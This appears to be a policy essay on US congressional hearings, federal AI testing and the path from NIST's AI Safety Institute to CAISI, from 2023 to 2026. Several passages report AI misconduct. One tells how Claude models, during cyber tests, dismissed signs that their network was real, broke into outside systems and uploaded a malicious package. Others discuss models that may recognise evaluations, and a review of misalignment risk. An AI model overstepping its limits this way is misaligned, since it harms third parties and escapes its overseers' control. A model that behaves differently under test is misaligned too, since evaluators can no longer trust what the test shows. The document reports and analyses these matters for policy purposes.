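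The test is to look at tasks where a sympathetic reader cannot affect the mark. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, but Lean checks only what is written, not what the author might have meant. Marking the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* also depends little on the reader's generosity.

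The Magic 8 Ball comparison no longer describes what these systems can do. It was already a stretch in 2023, when Kratsios's company provided services for leading models that included fine-tuning, which is further training beyond predicting ordinary text. A regulator may not need to decide whether the systems "understand" anything, because the answer doesn't affect whether a proof is correct or code runs.

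Bender's warning about evaluation still applies, but more narrowly. It holds where the measure is a human impression, as when users rate a chatbot's sympathy or find its explanation of its own answer convincing, and where someone treats an exam score as evidence of good judgment at work. Bender also drew the wider conclusion that talk of existential risk from AI distracted from real harms such as discrimination and surveillance. That does not follow from her argument about meaning, because a system could do serious damage without understanding anything, and testers can investigate both kinds of harm.

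### Who should pay for better tests

Watney considered the lack of good tests a market failure. Companies earn more from new products than from a general understanding of how models reach decisions, and they prefer to publicize benchmarks that make them look good. The public benefits from trustworthy systems and common tests, so he wanted the government to fund both. Tabassi offered some evidence that public testing is worthwhile. She cited a 2010 NIST study, which estimated that Americans would have spent an extra 3.5 billion hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009 without the agency's shared tests of search technology. However, NIST was assessing its own program, and nobody can check the estimate against what would have happened without it.

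Companies fund some of this work. Watney cited Anthropic's research as an example of early progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and Scale AI helped to make *Humanity's Last Exam*. His argument better supports the need for independent research on a larger scale than the idea that companies would do nothing. He noted that OpenAI's grant program for defensive cybersecurity had only $1 million, and suggested that the National Science Foundation assemble a larger fund with companies and philanthropies.

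Watney's most ambitious proposal was an interpretability program as large as the Human Genome Project, to chart what happens inside advanced models. If it worked, inspectors could check directly how a model reaches its answers instead of inferring it from the model's behavior. Watney admitted that the analogy was imperfect. One difference is that the genome is fairly stable, while developers replace their models every few months, so a map of one model might be of limited use for the next.

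Watney and Kratsios both supported a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power that only large companies could then afford. Without it, university researchers often cannot repeat a company's tests. Watney also wanted research on how to share models with outside testers, including who should see them and who should pay. Testers looking for dangerous abilities may need the base model, before the developer adapts it for release, while those studying what customers will encounter may need the deployed version.

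Kratsios put more emphasis on testing as a service. He told the House Science Committee that Scale's published method combined automated assessment with human evaluation. Automated tests are cheap to repeat and can cover thousands of cases, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. People can notice an unexpected failure or judge a long answer, though they cost more and are less consistent. Combining the two is sensible, though Scale also sold this service.

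He suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories assess the most advanced models because they have supercomputers, experts in many fields and ties to universities. These are good reasons to do heavy computation there, but NIST had a longer record of designing tests that competing companies accept. Assessing frontier models probably requires both abilities.

The witnesses' main example of human testing was an event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, held with White House support, where more than 2,000 participants red-teamed eight leading language models on a platform built by Scale. Kratsios said it demonstrated how important testing was for development and safe deployment. Watney made the more modest claim that it helped build a community of people with red-teaming skills, which is easier to defend. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the attackers'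 success rate is a poor estimate of how often a model fails in normal use, because volunteers trying to break a model don't represent ordinary users. A failed attack also doesn't show that a more skilled attacker would fail.

By 2026 outside reviewers were gaining more access to AI companies, but they still could not measure some of the most important things. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, thought the claim was probably right as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment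 with confidence. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. If so, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, however carefully the tester calculates the score. Face recognition testers do not have to worry that a program will recognize the test and behave differently.

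The October review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on much greater access to private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An outside scientist would have had to check the reasoning without most of the data.

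## How members saw federal standards work, and what Congress did next

Four members published detailed statements for the October hearing, and all four treated standards and measurement as the place to start. They differed on whether binding rules should follow, and how soon. Three of the four are Democrats, so the comparison is lopsided. House Science Committee Republicans' *Oversight & Investigations Chair Jay Obernolte Delivers Remarks on AI Risk Management* (2023) is a video of his opening remarks, posted on the committee's website without a text, so this section relies mostly on Lucas for the Republican view.

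### Agreement on the first step

Lucas was "very pleased" with the NIST framework and credited the years of advice from companies, government and universities that went into it. He called the European Union's approach "particularly prescriptive". He also accused the White House of issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" when it could have been building on NIST's work. He said he was not against all regulation, but he wanted any new requirements to come methodically and in the open.

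Stevens (2023), in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, described the same White House record as a "swift response". She counted the AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from 2022, among its achievements. Lofgren had said in June that regulation might be necessary. By October she believed it would be, though she wanted it to leave room for innovation.

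The two parties nearly agreed on what to do next. Lucas said Congress could not rush to regulate before it knew what tools it needed. Stevens said "it's very hard to regulate what you can't measure." Lofgren said Congress should lay the technical groundwork while the debate over rules went on. Foushee put test methods first among her principles, followed by federal money for research into the benefits and risks of AI systems.

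Lucas, though, thought this groundwork had to be done before Congress regulated, while Lofgren saw it as preparation for rules she already expected. Neither said how good the tests would have to be before Congress acted, so they could support the same research bills for years without settling their disagreement.

Stevens's remark is most convincing for limits on performance. A rule that capped the number of tumors a diagnostic tool could miss would need an agreed way to count the misses. But a lender needs no benchmark to tell applicants that software scored them, and Bender was asking for duties like that. Congress could have begun with those duties in 2023, so waiting for better measurement was partly a policy choice.

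### Purchasing rules and trained staff

Lofgren asked how Congress could encourage good practice, and her main example was federal purchasing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had often argued that the government could influence the market by requiring risk management for AI systems that agencies and contractors adopt. Such a rule needs no new regulator, since a company that wants the contract has to accept its terms. It would do little about software the government doesn't buy, such as the systems private lenders use.

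She saw two obstacles: immature standards and a shortage of people able to apply them. The AI RMF illustrates the first, because it lets organizations choose which outcomes to pursue, so a contract that only required suppliers to use it would be hard to enforce. Stevens concentrated on the shortage of people. She said federal agencies, regulators and most companies deploying AI lacked staff who could understand AI risks and respond to them. The shortage is a particular problem for the use-case approach, which requires every sector's regulator to have its own experts.

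Lofgren also asked for tests and standards that could track how AI systems use copyrighted work. She thought creators and AI companies would need them whatever policy they eventually agreed on.

The government has made some progress on purchasing. NIST lists an agreement between its AI testing center and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support evaluations of AI models at the point of purchase. But testing helps only if someone is prepared to act on bad results. In January 2026 Lofgren asked Kratsios, by then the White House science adviser, whether agencies were still using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. She said it had produced thousands of sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, Kratsios replied that he was not involved in GSA's purchasing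 decisions and referred her to a budget office memo on safeguards. He also said agencies should remove employees who misused such tools. That would address misuse inside government, but Lofgren objected to the government paying xAI at all.

The House Science Committee took until June 2026 to approve a bill on staffing, Lofgren's Workforce for AI Trust Act. The vote was 35 to 0. According to the committee's summary, the bill would fund fellowships and training through the National Science Foundation and have NIST describe the skills that AI work requires.

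### Which risks deserve attention

The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bender called discussion of "fantastical, malevolent, autonomous thinking machines" a deflection and a distraction. She argued that it treated the technology, rather than people's choices, as the danger, and drew attention away from existing harms to imaginary scenarios. The existing harms she listed included discrimination in housing and hiring, surveillance, the exploitation of workers who help build AI systems, and cuts to social services through automated decisions.

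Foushee took a milder view. She also thought existential risks rested on speculation, but she considered them a legitimate subject for research and didn't want them placed above "concrete, tangible concerns" such as bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation. In the hearing charter, the committee's staff had mentioned both immediate harms and long-term risks.

Some events of 2026 partly test Bender's premises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had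 dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

Bender was right that human choices matter here. People designed the tests, misconfigured them and gave the models false information, and Anthropic is responsible for the result. But the models' behavior mattered too. A more cautious model might have stopped when it noticed signs of a real network, and an investigator who looked only at the human errors would have missed this. Finding a fault in the technology doesn't excuse its developer and, if anything, adds to the developer's responsibility.

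The charge of distraction has held up less well. AI systems have now done real damage that nobody asked for. These incidents also don't fit Foushee's ranking, because they were both breaches of cybersecurity, which she put among the concrete concerns, and small failures of control, which people worried about existential risk want to study. They were far from catastrophic, and they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. But they show that a model can cause this kind of trouble without malice or sentience, so the picture of a malevolent machine was the wrong thing to argue about.

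Bender could still reply that attention is limited. Lawmakers did become more interested in the risk of losing control of AI. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described growing concern after the cyber incidents, and reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Federal interest in discrimination by AI declined, but talk of existential risk doesn't seem to have had much to do with it. More directly, the White House told NIST in 2025 to take diversity, equity and inclusion out of the AI RMF. Kratsios defended the revision in January 2026 as a way to remove "political rhetoric" from the agency's work.

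### The letter of December 2023

On 14 December, two months after the hearing, the leaders of the full committee and both subcommittees, from both parties, wrote jointly to NIST. Executive Order 14110 had given the agency new work on AI, and NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would also fund outside researchers. In their letter, the members supported NIST's leading role but questioned the research field it was about to fund.

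A press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2023) quotes the members' complaint that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and don't benefit from revision after expert criticism. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to award money transparently and hold its research partners to scientific standards, and they asked for a briefing. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) also reported that the members asked how NIST would distribute money and who would oversee it.

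The members had reason to ask because, according to Lucas's spokeswoman, NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, that the agency planned to make two grants for AI safety research. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023) reported her account, along with a research partnership between NIST and RAND, whose head had testified to the committee in June. Three days gave other applicants very little time to come forward. NIST may have had good reasons for its choice, but it was fair to ask what they were.

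The criticism of the research is harder to judge. In a footnote, the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work that fell short on peer review. RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented the report, which it said had gone through its usual quality checks, including peer review. RAND was describing its own process, so the strength of its reply depends partly on how independent the reviewers were. The members' complaint about definitions was fair, but it applied equally to work they liked. In October, Tabassi had described similar disagreement about fairness. Weak methods justify both careful grant-making and funding for better research.

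NIST's only known public reply came from a spokesperson, who told WIRED that the agency had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels". On 19 December NIST asked companies and outside experts for advice on standards for evaluating and red-teaming models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted the request. The request made NIST's thinking on standards more open, but it did not cover how the agency had chosen its grant recipients.

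### From AISI to CAISI

AISI had existed for about a year and a half when the Trump administration changed its name and purpose. NIST (2025) reported in June 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the president's direction, had announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. In its announcement, as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the administration criticized past "censorship and regulations", although AISI belonged to an agency with no regulatory power.

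Much of the testing continued under the new name. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek in late 2025, tested the company's V4 Pro model in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2 from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The range of risks narrowed. NIST says on its page for the center, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Staff also look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. The center's listed duties do not include discrimination or privacy, which were prominent at the 2023 hearing.

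The center also has to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This advocacy may conflict with its testing work, since a foreign regulator has less reason to trust a safety assessment from a body whose duties include opposing that regulator's rules.

### Kratsios returns to the committee

When Kratsios appeared before Obernolte's subcommittee on 14 January 2026, he again argued for sector-specific rules, with AI medical diagnostics as an example, and against a single set of rules for all AI. He now also argued for national legislation to limit the "tremendous patchwork" of state laws, as he called it according to Lima-Strong's transcript. He said the patchwork favored big companies with the money to comply.

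In 2026 Kratsios put less emphasis on federal testing than he had in 2023, when he wanted the government to expand it, including at the national laboratories. Obernolte praised CAISI's evaluations as a "toolbox" that would save each sector's regulator from duplicating work. Kratsios answered mainly about standards, saying the center should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at". He also approved of its change from a safety institute to one focused on standards and innovation.

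The two positions are compatible, because a good standard usually needs a good test, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models. Still, Kratsios's emphasis changed noticeably, and the job he held each time could have influenced it. In 2023 he worked for a company that sold testing, and in 2026 he worked for an administration that had just removed "safety" from the center's name.

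Obernolte asked Kratsios whether Congress should put CAISI into law. Kratsios called it "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and described what it should do, but he didn't say whether Congress should act. MeriTalk nevertheless reported that he agreed.

The two sides also disagreed about resources. Stevens said the fiscal 2026 budget had cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory program. Kratsios said the administration had kept its proposed spending on AI research steady while trying to cut spending elsewhere. Both could be right, since Stevens was talking about a single agency and Kratsios's claim covered AI research across the government. But CAISI relies on the rest of NIST for much of its work on guidelines and standards, so cuts there might still hurt the center even if the AI budget is protected.

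### The attempt to put the center into law

Obernolte wanted legislation to provide continuity. The Biden administration had created a body and the Trump administration had remade it, although its functions stayed largely the same. He thought it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for a long-term job. The committee had already tried to give AI research and standards firmer backing, including through bills it approved in September 2024, which Hendrix (2024) covered in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. But the center still had no statute of its own when Obernolte questioned Kratsios.

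In June 2026 Obernolte pursued two bills. The larger was a discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) opens with a title on governing frontier AI. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish risk frameworks and reports on their models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify private organizations to audit the companies' compliance. The draft would also override many state AI laws.

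A Republican who had co-chaired the October hearing was now working with a Democrat to propose binding duties for the largest developers. This goes well beyond the voluntary approach that members of both parties praised in 2023. Much of the argument has moved to the states. Lofgren said in January that she would not defend every state AI law, but she objected to blocking states while Congress passed nothing itself.

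The smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would do little more than establish the center and set its tasks. The committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explainability and interpretability (proposed by Foushee), and a requirement to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. Foushee withdrew another amendment, on child safety assessments. The committee approved nine other bills with it, including one for the National AI Research Resource that Watney and Kratsios had supported in 2023. Several of the others would have NIST produce voluntary guidelines or run voluntary programs, much as the 2020 Act had done.

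The June vote is the last confirmed step for H.R. 9363, which had not become law by early December. The bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not pass both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

Members agreed on the center more easily than on its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's funding level "insufficient" and proposed raising it fivefold, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on hiring technical experts, so the bill still limited hiring that could ease the shortage Stevens described in 2023. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more funding but wanted to settle the amount later. The Institute for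 Progress (IFP), Watney's think tank, has estimated what the center needs to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the amount in the larger bill.

| Amount per year | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Money Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
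| $15 million | CAISI's operating budget | IFP |
| $20 million | Authorization in H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
| At least $84 million | Estimated need | IFP |
| $100 million | Authorization in the Obernolte-Trahan draft | FedScoop |

An authorization only permits spending, and appropriators can provide less. The $10 million and $15 million figures probably measure different things, since an operating budget can include money from other sources. Even if Congress passed H.R. 9363 and funded it in full, CAISI would get less than a quarter of what IFP thinks it needs. IFP advocates for this spending, and its estimate covers a broad list of tasks, but Obernolte independently arrived at an estimate of similar size.

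### Who runs the center

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center was renamed CAISSI after President Trump's September order to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies were still using the old term in December. H.R. 9363 would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

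The White House has also become more involved in the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. CAISI also shares AI testing with more powerful departments. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a June order that set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and involved the defense, treasury and homeland security departments as well as Commerce.

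The center continues to lead unclassified evaluations and publish guidance. In the autumn it issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which the summer's break-ins had made urgent. On 24 November it released NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

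Closer White House involvement could give CAISI more influence over other agencies, which a small office inside NIST would otherwise struggle to get. It could also make the center's results look political, which Kratsios told the committee he wanted NIST to avoid. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or rename. Whether it would also protect the center's findings from the White House depends on who Congress lets appoint the director and withhold reports.
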